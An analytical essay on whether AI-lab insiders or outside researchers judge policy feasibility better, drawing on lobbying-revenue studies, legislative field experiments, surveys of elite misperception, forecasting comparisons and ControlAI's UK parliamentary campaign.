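Money can make former employees more cautious about what they say. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, refused to sign, even though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released former staff from the promise.

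That ended one threat, but former staff who still own shares in a lab have a reason to hope it does well, and ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it does not free them to tell a think tank how their company decides what to release.

Outside evaluators feel some of the same pressure. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's work.

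### Lab knowledge in Washington

People who know how a lab works do not necessarily know how a bill becomes law. In April 2026, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* described sweeping proposals from the heads of AI companies and said they might prove unrealistic. OpenAI had called for tax reform and a four-day working week, among other things. Congress has struggled for years to agree on much narrower rules for privacy and social media.

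The labs do employ people who understand politics, however. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, is a longtime political operative, and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, worked at the National Security Council under President Obama. Lehane told Axios that OpenAI was concentrating on the states, where its proposals had a better chance. He probably learned to make that kind of feasibility judgement in politics. The labs hired people who already had this knowledge, which suggests that staff don't gain it by building models.

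It is also unclear whether the chief executives misunderstood Washington. Axios points out that a company can propose something it knows will fail and later say that it warned everyone. A desk researcher might mistake such a proposal for a bad forecast, but someone on the lab's policy team would know whether it was public relations.

### Where the useful work gets done

People who worry about the risks of AI disagree about whether to join a lab. The case for joining is strongest in technical work. Lab staff have access to better models, more computing power, and unpublished data on which safety techniques work. Some of them can also put a technique into use, whereas an outsider can only recommend it. As AI does more of the research, access to the best models should matter more.

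The main argument for staying outside a lab is independence. A government that wants to check a lab's claims will be reluctant to rely on the lab's employees, and even a former link to a lab can be a problem. In April, for example, the Commerce Department dropped a former Anthropic researcher as head of CAISI, though a different administration might have decided otherwise. Outsiders can also criticise a company without risking their jobs, and any lab can use the research they publish. They are more likely to notice if everyone inside a lab shares a mistaken belief about a model.

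Secret knowledge can make people worse at listening. In 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger that officials with high clearances listen to anyone else while wondering what that person would say "if he knew what I know", and eventually stop listening. A lab employee who has seen the next model's scores might dismiss a think tank's paper for the same reason. The employee may be right if the paper forecasts what models will do next year, but the scores may not matter if it is about who should pay when a model causes harm.

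Whether someone can do more to reduce risks from inside a lab or outside it depends largely on what that lab lacks. Another capable employee can help if the lab's leaders already want to reduce risks. But if they would act only under pressure, someone outside has more freedom to apply it, although a few sympathetic employees could still use outsiders' techniques.

The events of 2026 suggest that lab staff and outsiders need each other for policy work. In August some of Anthropic's staff knew that the acceleration might exceed a factor of two, but the public report omitted this. METR could disclose it in November only because Anthropic had given it access. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

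## What contacts and position are worth: lobbying data and field experiments

Frontier labs mostly choose what to publish about themselves, but American law makes lobbyists disclose who pays them. Reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 list the client, the lobbyists who did the work, the issues they covered and the sum involved. By matching these reports to records of who once worked for whom in Congress, economists can estimate how much clients will pay for someone who has worked there and what they value about that experience.

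People with some federal government experience accounted for 56% of lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Why Lobbyists Get Paid* (2012). Critics say these people sell access to their old employers, but lobbyists usually disagree. In a 1989 survey cited in *The Power of K Street*, by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, lobbyists rated knowledge of policy and procedure above personal connections. Comparing pay cannot settle the argument, because a former aide has both contacts and know-how and may have been unusually able to begin with.

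### When a senator leaves

In *Revolving door lobbyists* (2012), the same three economists separated the two by tracking the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator when that senator left office. In *Economists calculate true value of 'who' you know, rather than 'what'* (2012), a University of Warwick press release, Draca describes these as cases "in which knowledge did not change, but connections did". Revenue fell immediately, by 24% on average, and the drop lasted at least three years.

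Suppose a lobbyist named Ruth Keller spent eight years as an aide to a senator on the Commerce Committee and now brings in $400,000 a year lobbying for chip and cloud companies. In January the senator retires. Keller knows as much about export rules and Senate procedure as she did in December, but an average fall of 24% would cut her revenue by $96,000 a year, to $304,000. If it stayed there, she would lose $288,000 over three years.

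Clients were paying $96,000 for one connection. The remaining $304,000 may not all have been for Keller's expertise, since she may know aides in a dozen other offices and some clients may have come to her because of her firm's name.

That connection also had two parts. The senator used to take Keller's calls, and Keller knew how the senator thought, for example that he would accept a reporting rule for AI companies but never a licence. The second part is relational knowledge, and it became useless to clients on the same day as the first. We can't tell from the study how much clients paid for each part, so 24% is roughly the most that relational knowledge about one senator was worth to the average lobbyist's clients, and the true figure could be much lower.

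Revenue did not slip gradually before the senator left, as it should have if the drop came from weaker aides working for fading senators and declining along with them. The drop also appears in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, according to an excerpt from the working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

The loss was larger when the departing senator was more senior or sat on more powerful committees. Former aides were also more likely to stop lobbying once their senator left. Both findings fit the view that clients were paying for a connection to someone with power.

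The percentage applies more easily to other cases than the dollar figures do. Conversable Economist quotes a loss of about $182,000 a year at median revenue, which implies that the lobbyist brought in about $760,000 a year. The same passage puts average "weighted" revenue at about $349,000, presumably by dividing each contract among the lobbyists who worked on it. The same percentage of that figure would be a loss of about $84,000.

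### Following people from one subject to another

If contacts matter more than subject knowledge, lobbyists should change subject when their contacts do. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tested this in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, using records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. The median donation was $500.

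They then looked at politicians who moved to new committees. When a member of Congress moved from health to defence, for instance, a connected lobbyist was more likely than other lobbyists to start working on defence too. Connected pairs of lobbyists and politicians had 17% to 77% more new issues in common than the average pair. The lower figure is safer because it allows for fixed differences between lobbyists and between politicians. Lobbyists followed only politicians of their own party.

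Donations are an imperfect sign of a relationship, since they picked up only about 40% of the pairs in which the lobbyist had once worked for the politician. But the pattern is hard to explain if clients hire lobbyists mainly for their subject expertise, because a health expert doesn't gain expertise in defence when a politician they know moves to a defence committee.

Expertise also had some value. Bertrand and colleagues classed lobbyists as specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, by value, was on one issue. Among the non-specialists connected to a typical politician, 17% belonged to the other party, and the share among specialists was about nine percentage points higher. A politician who wanted reliable information might cross party lines for specialists in particular, but one who only wanted to trade favours would have no reason to. Such ties were still fairly rare.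 Specialists from the other party made up 7.6% of a politician's connected lobbyists, compared with 59.1% for non-specialists from the politician's own party.

Clients paid more for contacts than for expertise. The average report from a lobbying firm was worth $63,200. Having someone on the team with a connection to a politician who dealt with the issue added 8 to 10%, or about $5,100 to $6,300, while having a specialist on the issue added 3 to 5%, or about $1,900 to $3,200. White House experience carried the largest premium of any background the study measured, at about 20% for a team in which everyone had it.

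Expertise can be just as useful as contacts and still command a lower price, because prices also depend on how many people can supply a thing. A Senate committee may badly need someone to explain how labs test models for dangerous abilities, but if 500 people can do it and only three know the chair well, clients will pay more for the three. Bertrand and colleagues also found no sign that specialists earned more when Congress became busier with their issue. Non-specialists started lobbying on it instead. If AI follows the same pattern, a surge of AI bills will bring in many lobbyists who know legislators but are new to AI.

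### Uncertain times and unregistered advisers

Several lobbyists usually share a contract, so Bertrand and colleagues divided its value equally among them for some of their measures. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* (Ban, Palmer and Schneer, 2019) instead estimates how much each lobbyist added, called Lobbyist Value Added, and finds that earlier measures understated what the best lobbyists contribute. Former congressional staffers brought in more than their peers during times of political uncertainty, while former members of Congress brought in more overall.

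For the members, Ban and colleagues compared people who narrowly won election with people who narrowly lost. The two groups are probably about equally able and well connected at home, so the difference in later revenue should come mostly from having served. Staffers don't win their jobs in close elections, so it is harder to rule out that those who became lobbyists were simply good at it.

The result for staffers makes sense if clients cannot easily tell from public sources what will happen next. AI policy in 2026 has been hard to predict in this way. In the two weeks between the cancelled executive order on model testing and its replacement, a company with money at stake would have paid well for someone who knew the administration from the inside. But anxious clients may also pay for reassurance, so higher fees in uncertain times do not show that former staffers predicted events any better.

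Some former insiders never appear in the lobbying records. People don't have to register if lobbying takes up less than 20% of the time they work for a client, and nobody systematically checks. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, joined the law firm Alston and Bird as a "policy advisor". The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, but he did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

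d’Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2020), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, asked whether such cases were typical. They found that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20% when an unregistered former congressional official joined. A 2023 version of the paper by d’Este and colleagues gives more detail. It covers 129 large lobbying firms between 1998 and 2012 and 43 unregistered people, 35 of them former staffers and eight former members.

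Revenue was fairly flat in the two years before a firm first hired a former official and then jumped, which suggests that the correlation doesn't arise just because growing firms hire former officials. To check whether any additional employee would have had the same effect, the economists sampled other unregistered employees who had never worked in Congress and found no comparable rise. The former officials added about as much revenue as a registered lobbyist of median skill, which is surprising if they really spent less than a fifth of their time on lobbying.

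This study does not separate contacts from know-how, since people who have worked in Congress bring both. A former committee counsel might raise a firm's revenue by phoning old colleagues, or by telling its registered lobbyists which subcommittee to approach and when. The study does show that public records miss some of the value of inside experience. They would miss even more in AI policy, where many semi-insiders work for think tanks and advocacy groups, which the study does not cover.

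### What the fees do not measure

These studies measure what clients are willing to pay for, not whether the lobbyist's information is true. Suppose that before her senator retires, Keller tells a cloud company that he is leaning towards supporting a bill to license AI models and that she can talk him out of it. The company pays her $50,000. The bill dies in committee, as most bills do, and the company renews her contract. Neither Keller nor the company learns whether the senator ever supported the bill.

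A client may also hire a well-connected lobbyist to show its board that it is doing something, or to stop a rival from hiring the same person. Lobbyists may well be overconfident about what they can achieve, and a client who hears only one forecast has little to compare it with. Over many years, clients might stop paying people who are usually wrong, so the fees are probably some evidence of useful knowledge, though much weaker evidence than a scored forecast.

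Fees are also weak evidence of whether lobbying changes what legislators do. A better test is to choose at random which legislators hear from a lobbyist and then compare them with the rest.

### A desk in the veterans' caucus

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist now at the University of Chicago, began running such experiments as a doctoral student. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Zelizer describes approaching the speaker's chief of staff in a Southern state legislature and offering to start a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. The legislature already had one for veterans' affairs, and its members agreed to let Zelizer study them in return for work as an unpaid intern.

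In 2015 Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators. Each heard about four bills, picked at random from 16, and got a one-page summary and about 15 minutes of discussion. One bill would have kept students in military training from running out of scholarship money early because of their extra classes. Briefing legislators on a bill raised the share who cosponsored it, or publicly signed on as supporters, by about five percentage points, from just under 10%.

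More cosponsors did not guarantee success. The scholarship bill failed because it would have cost perhaps half a million dollars a year, and the state had to balance its budget.

Having a desk in the legislators' offices also gave Zelizer an idea for what to measure. Legislators shared offices in pairs, and their two assistants sat in a common room with Zelizer. The assistants talked all day, so it soon became obvious that a legislator who passed a briefing on would pass it to the colleague next door. Zelizer therefore tested whether briefing one legislator changed the other's position, and found that it did, by about 60% as much as a direct briefing. Someone working only from documents could have learned from a floor plan who shared an office, but probably wouldn't have thought to check.

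### The same facts from a staffer and an advocate

Zelizer's next experiments compared messengers. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four of them, run in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018.

The first was in the same Southern legislature and covered 81 of the 99 members of its lower house. A staffer for the veterans' caucus and an outside advocate prepared to deliver the same information about 16 bills. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and still attended caucus meetings. Random assignment determined which legislators each would brief and on which four bills. The advocate met 22 of 24 assigned legislators in person, and the staffer met 25 of 29.

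The other three experiments took place in a Northern legislature with higher pay and year-round sessions. A private college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association for colleges sent legislators a page of research on student aid or building grants. The outcome was whether a legislator tweeted in support. In the first two of these experiments, the college's lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent the research only to some, so the comparison isolates the effect of the research.

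| Date | Messenger and method | Legislators in the study | Support without the briefing | Support with it | Adjusted effect, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Caucus staffer, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| March 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| May 2016 | College lobbyist, email | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
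| January 2017 | College lobbyist, email and post | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| March 2018 | Trade association president, email | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the three lobbyists had a measurable effect, although they all knew the legislature well and had good relationships there. Being lobbied two years in a row made no difference either.

Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information does work when it comes from a staffer, but their evidence is weaker than the raw percentages suggest. Support was 10.4 points higher among legislators whom the staffer briefed, but the staffer had by chance been assigned a disproportionate share of two popular bills. Adjusting for that reduces the difference to 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +10. The experiment was also small. With a standard error of 3.1 points, it had only a little more than a one-in-three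 chance of detecting a true effect of five points.

The staffer's result was about the same size as the one from 2015, and together they make it fairly likely that briefings from inside the legislature had some effect. The difference between the staffer and the advocate is less certain, because only one person filled each role. The staffer appears to have been Zelizer, who had delivered the earlier briefings and returned in 2016 to repeat them. A researcher repeating the experiment may simply have been better at briefing than a volunteer doing it for the first time.

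Zelizer's position itself may have mattered most. He was an unpaid intern with one earlier session's experience, and the advocate had been an intern there too. If legislators trusted Zelizer more, a likely reason is that he worked for them, while the advocate was asking them for something.

Crawford (2023), in *The Buzz*, a newsletter for public-affairs professionals, draws a different lesson from the experiment and advises lobbyists to give their information to a legislator's staff and let the staff pass it on. That may be good advice, but the experiment didn't test it, because the staffer was not relaying a lobbyist's message. Legislators might become just as wary of a staffer who did.

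Research on Congress also suggests that position affects whose advice counts. Christian Fong of the University of Michigan studied members who joined a committee mid-session. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. This is a sizeable change, since they already agreed on 73% of votes. But members learn a lot on a committee, so their colleagues may have been responding to better advice as well as to the new position.

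### Why pay for lobbying that changes nothing?

Clients pay a lot for contacts, yet three well-connected lobbyists won no measurable gains. One possible explanation is timing. The experiments began after other people had drafted the bills, and clients may pay mostly for earlier work, such as getting a clause into a draft or persuading a committee chair to ignore a bill. Counting tweets or cosponsors would not detect this work. The experiments in the Northern legislature also left out the people a client would most want to reach, namely party leaders and, in one experiment, key committee leaders as well.

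Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbying a legislator's staff over dinner raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, while talking to them in the capitol building had no such effect. Emailing a page of research is a much weaker test of what a good contact can do.

Clients may also be paying too much. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), which models votes in Congress on the environment, health care, immigration and trade, finds that lobbying has only modest effects on how members vote. A modest effect can still be worth the money if a vote is close and a company stands to lose billions.

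### Fellows, contacts and turnover in AI policy

For AI policy, the experiments suggest that working inside an office can affect whether anyone uses a piece of information, even if the person who brings it has no special knowledge. A senator might act on a page about chip exports from a TechCongress fellow but not on the same page from a think tank researcher. When insiders get better results than outsiders, some of the difference may therefore come from their position. A desk researcher could not gain that advantage through interviews, but it is not evidence for the strong version of the claim, which is about knowledge.

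But veterans' bills are an easy case, because most legislators like veterans and nobody else was lobbying on those 16 bills. A senator considering an AI bill may hear from several labs, a governor and the White House in the same week, so one staffer's briefing would presumably count for less. A fellow might also be less credible if the senator thinks the fellow works for whoever pays the stipend. Nobody has run the experiment with AI bills or with outside-funded fellows.

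The evidence that contacts lose value is stronger. Keller kept about three-quarters of her revenue when her senator retired, probably because she had other contacts and skills. Someone whose work depends on two or three ministerial advisers, as Segerie's does in France, could lose far more in one election. For anyone planning a career, it would be safer to know people in several offices and both parties.

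Cooling-off rules make the loss worse for people who leave government to lobby. Since 2007, senior Senate staff have had to wait a year before lobbying their former colleagues. Conversable Economist quotes the economists' view that such bans could deter people from lobbying because their assets are "perishable". A year's wait can remove much of the value of knowing who handled AI for a particular senator, but it does little to reduce the value of knowing how to audit a model. The prospect of lobbying work may also affect how staffers behave before they leave. According to LegiStorm's *Revolving door in Congress*, moves from Congress into lobbying rose sharply in 2025.

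People who leave a post don't always lose their influence, though. A senator who retires gives up a vote, but a former presidential adviser may still be able to call the president, as David Sacks's call about the testing order showed.

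## How accurate insiders' judgements are

A company that hires a former Senate aide as a lobbyist rarely finds out how often the aide's predictions come true. Researchers have tested the accuracy of people in similar positions, though mostly on narrower questions and almost never on AI. They have checked congressional staff's beliefs about what voters want against polls, and lobbyists' beliefs about what they achieved against the laws that passed. They have also compared the forecasts of intelligence analysts, who can read classified reports, with those of volunteers who can't.

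### What congressional staff think voters want

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a survey of the most senior policy staff on Capitol Hill. In August 2016 the researchers emailed the chief of staff and legislative director in every office and got 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Each respondent estimated what percentage of people in their district or state agreed with five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide emissions, repeal of the Affordable Care Act (President Obama's health law), infrastructure spending, and a higher minimum wage. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates of local opinion from large national surveys.

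The staff judged public opinion in their own districts and states poorly. Support for background checks ranged from 73% to 95% across districts and states, yet 91% of staffers underestimated it in their own. Staffers in close races did little better. Republican staffers who expected their boss to win by only two points were off by an estimated 43 points on background checks. Of all staffers, 78% underestimated support for carbon limits. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the health law, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it.

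The estimates of local opinion are also imperfect, but not by enough to explain errors this large. For carbon limits, earlier checks had put the district estimates within about seven points of independent local polls, and 72% of staffers were off by more than that.

Respondents had worked in Congress for nine years on average, but those with longer service were no more accurate on any of the five policies. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition would predict this, since a chief of staff almost never learns what share of the district really supports a carbon limit. The staffers' own opinions mattered much more. Supporters' and opponents' estimates differed by 17 to 36 points, depending on the policy.

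Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and membership groups also made larger errors. This could partly reflect the choice of policies. On guns, carbon and wages, most constituents took the more liberal side, so staffers with conservative contacts were more likely to misjudge their views. The pattern might have been different on policies where most constituents took the more conservative side.

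An experiment in the same survey suggests how contact could mislead staff. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of staffers thought the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. That fell to 34% when the writers were ordinary constituents and 29% when they belonged to a nonprofit citizens' group. Each version went to only 17 to 36 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between company employees and the other two groups is wide.

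Congressional offices log the calls, emails and letters they receive, and desk researchers can't see those logs. But the people who contact Congress are not typical voters, so an office with a lot of private information about its constituents can still know less about their views than someone who has read a good poll.

British ministers also hear about AI from a lopsided group. lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI, counted the AI meetings that ministers at the science department disclosed between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, but anyone who judged opinion on AI from those meetings would have a very skewed sample.

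The staff survey tests one part of judging feasibility, which is predicting whether voters would object. It does not test whether staff can predict what their own boss or a committee will do.

### Officials and think tanks make the same mistake

The political scientists Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira asked a wider group of senior people outside elected office to estimate public support for ten policies. The group included federal officials, judges' clerks, lobbyists, political journalists and think tank researchers, but left out Congress. Furnas says in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024) that people who strongly favoured a policy overestimated public support for it by about 12 percentage points, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about as much. This is false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how much others share one's opinions.

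Other researchers, Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024), tested the result in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*. They reran the original analysis, replaced the measure of public opinion with one from a separate national survey taken at the same time, and tried different statistical models. The finding, which they put at about ten points in each direction, largely held.

This study comes closer than the congressional survey to comparing insiders with desk researchers, because its sample included both federal officials and think tank staff. Furnas found false consensus in both groups, with no real difference between occupations. He also found that strong partisans, and people who trusted only their own side's information sources, did not make larger errors than others.

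Foreign-policy specialists err in another way, by greatly overestimating how isolationist the public is. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared guesses about public opinion by 4,852 officials, congressional staff, academics, journalists and others with the answers of 13,687 members of the public. The surveys ran from 2004 to 2024 and covered 24 questions, such as whether trade is good for the American economy. The average guess was close to the public's actual answer on only one. Even specialists who favoured an active foreign policy themselves underestimated how many voters agreed with them.

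Across the 24 questions, guesses had almost no correlation with actual support (0.06). In the studies of domestic policy that Kertzer and colleagues used for comparison, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.82, so people in those studies had at least a fair idea of which policies were more popular.

In 2018 the researchers added an experiment about a hypothetical invasion of one country by another. Some respondents read that NATO supported sending troops to push out the invader, and others read that NATO opposed it. NATO's support raised public approval by 19 points, while the specialists' guesses implied a rise of only four. The specialists underestimated approval by 43 points when NATO was in favour and by 28 when it was against. Ordinary Americans also guessed too low, but by 28 and 13 points. Experience in the civil service, in Congress or as a political appointee made no consistent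 difference to the specialists' accuracy.

However, Kertzer and colleagues cite work by Walgrave and colleagues in which politicians judged public opinion on domestic issues more accurately than citizens did.

Kertzer and colleagues use a simple model to explain why people sometimes assume too much agreement and sometimes too little:

guess about a group = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype of the group

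D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar people think the group is to themselves. Suppose an official fully supports licensing frontier AI models (scored as 100%) but pictures voters as caring only about prices, which would put their support at perhaps 20%. If the official sees voters as much like themselves, with D at 0.7, the guess is 76%. If D is 0.2, the guess is 36%. If true support were 60%, the official's guess could be 16 points too high or 24 points too low, depending only on how similar voters seemed.

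An adviser who has briefed a committee chair 40 times can remember how the chair acted before, which is better evidence than a stereotype or the adviser's own opinion. These surveys are therefore a poor guide to how well insiders know particular people. They do show that insiders can be confidently wrong about groups they rarely meet, and a policy's feasibility often depends on such groups. An adviser can know exactly how the chair reacts to unpopular bills and still give bad advice because they are wrong about which bills are unpopular.

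### Lobbyists who lost but reported success

Public opinion may be an unfair test for people whose expertise is in getting things done, but lobbyists ought at least to know whether they succeeded. Lyons, McKay and Reifler checked this in *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, using interviews with 776 American lobbyists that another team had published in 1993. Each lobbyist had discussed up to five proposals from a list of 77 on agriculture, health, energy and labour, and had said how much of what their client wanted they had achieved on each one. Lyons and colleagues looked up whether each proposal had become law by the time of the interviews.

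| Share of the client's objectives the lobbyist reported achieving | When the lobbyist's side got the outcome it wanted | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 28% |
| Few | 10% | 24% |
| About half | 14% | 16% |
| Most | 33% | 16% |
| All | 36% | 16% |

In nearly a third of the cases where their side lost, lobbyists said they had achieved most or all of their objectives. Some may have been right, since a lobbyist who fails to stop a bill may still get its worst clause removed, and one who fails to pass a bill may have found allies for the next attempt. But a claim to have achieved *all* of a client's objectives is harder to defend when the law went the other way. The interviews were anonymous and done for academic research, so the lobbyists had less reason to boast than they would with a client.

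Lobbyists who had worked in Congress were about five percentage points more likely to report achieving most or all of their aims than other lobbyists with the same outcomes. The gap was similar for lobbyists living in the Washington area and larger for very high earners. None of these groups won more often, and Washington residents won slightly less often. Lobbyists for public interest groups were 11 points less likely to report such success. Together these traits explain only a small part of the variation, so having worked in Congress is only weak evidence that a particular lobbyist exaggerates.

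These results are more relevant to insiders' testimony than to their forecasts. A former congressional fellow who says that a meeting changed a bill may be sincere but wrong. Staff at AI nonprofits might instead underestimate their influence if they resemble the public interest lobbyists in those interviews, though nobody has checked.

Lyons and colleagues also found that one lobbyist's account of success had a correlation of 0.37 with the actual outcome. When they averaged the accounts of everyone working on the same side of an issue, the correlation rose to 0.63. A desk researcher who wants to know whether a campaign worked should therefore interview several people who took part in it, even if one of them seems much better placed than the rest.

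### Forecasting with and without secrets

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) finds that a study by Goldstein and colleagues supports a much weaker conclusion than the well-known claim based on it. The claim is that "superforecasters", amateurs with outstanding records, beat intelligence analysts by 30% even though the analysts could see classified information. This would be strong evidence that inside knowledge is overrated if it were true.

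The analysts made their forecasts in a prediction market open only to people in the intelligence agencies. Participants used points instead of money to buy and sell shares in possible events, and the price served as the group's forecast. The outsiders were among the thousands of volunteers recruited by the Good Judgment Project, a research team. The 30% figure came from the project's most accurate way of combining its volunteers' forecasts. Many of these volunteers were not superforecasters, and the study did not test a group made up only of superforecasters.

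That method gave more weight to people with good records and then "extremised" the result, moving the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. One way is to square the odds. If the volunteers' weighted average is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3. Squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. This can help because each person tends to be cautious when they lack evidence that others have. The researchers picked the method after seeing how well it had done, though several other methods came within two percentage points of it.

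Most of the outside volunteers' advantage over the analysts disappeared in a like-for-like comparison. The volunteers' prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, but a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Which group appears more accurate therefore depends heavily on how one combines the forecasts.

Even with access to secrets, the analysts' market had no clear lead over the volunteers' market. But the comparison may understate what specialists know. A commenter on the review points out that an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble for fun. The analysts' market also had fairly few trades, which makes prices less reliable.

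The review found surprisingly few other fair comparisons of experts with skilled amateurs. In the best of them, health professionals and forecasters did about equally well. An unpublished one compared a crowd of experts with a crowd of forecasters, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

Researchers have also tested whether reading insiders' reports helps other analysts make more accurate forecasts. They took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, which the agencies regarded as high-quality work by leading experts, and turned each forecast into a question, such as whether two armed groups would clash before a certain date. Five experienced analysts, who were less expert on the reports' topics than the people who wrote them, gave their own probabilities, read the reports, and then gave new probabilities. When they changed their minds, they moved toward what they thought the report implied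 about 80% of the time. But reading the reports did not, on average, make their forecasts more accurate.

One reason may be that the reports were vague. On 83 of the questions, at least two analysts estimated the probability that the report implied. On 22 of these, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more, so one analyst might have taken a passage to mean 20% and another 70%. According to technicalities and colleagues, analysts who were better forecasters also drew more accurate forecasts from the reports, which makes it hard to separate the quality of a report from the skill of its reader.

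The experiment is relevant to whether insiders can pass on what they know. A congressional fellow who writes that a bill "could face headwinds" in committee may know something useful, but a desk researcher can't do much with that phrase. "I'd give it a 30% chance of a vote by June" would be more helpful, and someone could check it later.

All these questions were about world events, and the analysts were usually far from the people making the decisions. A Senate aide forecasting what their own committee will do has much better access to the decision-makers. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that secret documents reliably improve forecasts, but much weaker evidence against the idea that knowing one's colleagues does.

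### "Nobody will add their name"

The best-known failed prediction by insiders in AI policy came from British staffers and MPs, who told García Martínez and her colleagues at ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its signatories also ask the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

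García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that one in three of the lawmakers she had met by mid-May 2025 had signed. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, according to lgonza. The insiders' prediction, taken literally, was therefore wrong.

García Martínez draws a lesson about sample size. When people criticise an idea, she asks whether she has heard from two of them, five or twenty. If each lawmaker has the same chance *p* of signing and they decide independently, the chance that all *n* of those asked would refuse is

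(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one third, two people would both refuse 44% of the time, five would all refuse 13% of the time, and twenty would all refuse about 0.03% of the time. She does not say how many people gave the warning. If only a few did, it was quite likely that all the answers would be discouraging, even for a statement that a third of lawmakers would sign.

The true chance of a lawmaker signing was probably lower at the start. García Martínez says the first signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters had no colleagues' names to point to. If only one lawmaker in ten would have signed in late 2024, the chance of five lawmakers all refusing would have been 59%. The insiders may have given a fairly accurate description of Parliament as it was before the first ten names appeared.

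The staffers and MPs were predicting what others would do, but this calculation treats them as speaking only for themselves. They had presumably watched hundreds of colleagues decide which causes to support, and that experience should have been a better guide than their own reluctance. So the small sample only partly excuses their mistake. They may have assumed that other members shared their discomfort, or stereotyped MPs as too cautious for such a statement.

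Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy behind the campaign, offers another explanation. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) divides persuading a politician into four steps: getting attention, giving information, making the person care and getting them to act. Alfour thinks making them care is the easiest, because politicians naturally care about extinction once they hear of the risk, and most had never heard of it. This fits García Martínez's report that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used it for simple tasks such as help with a speech. A staffer who had never seen an MP hear the argument had no experience to base a prediction on.

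Alfour also blames different people from García Martínez, who attributes the prediction to staffers and MPs. Alfour writes that "many of these experts" at AI policy organisations and think tanks had warned that such topics were outside the Overton window, and adds, "They were wrong". If both accounts are right, people inside and outside Parliament made much the same mistake. The episode is then evidence only that being inside did not help here, not that insiders judge worse than outsiders.

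The prediction would have looked much better if it had included a number. A commenter on Alfour's post counted 35 signatories among the 650 MPs in the House of Commons. The other supporters sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. A staffer who had said "fewer than one MP in ten will sign" would have been right at that point. But only about 59 (42%) of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings were with the Commons, so most MPs had not yet had one, and the other 615 cannot all be counted as refusals.

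The people she met were also not a random sample. ControlAI wrote to as many parliamentarians as it could, and those who accepted a 45-minute meeting about AI were probably more interested than those who ignored the email. So a third of the people in these meetings could be willing to sign even if only a twentieth of Parliament was.

Signing was also easier than the word "extinction" suggests. An MP who backed the statement was agreeing that experts had warned of extinction, which was true, without predicting it themselves. García Martínez began with the experts' warning because she thought it more credible than making the claim herself. Signatories were also asking for regulation that the government had already promised. The staffers may have been imagining how a bolder statement would be received.

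Signing a statement is also different from making policy. The commenter searched for what five randomly chosen signatories had said about AI and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. Another commenter argued that lawmakers might sign a vague statement after a short briefing but would need much more persuading to pass a law that costs companies money. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes Britain's AI Bill as stalled.

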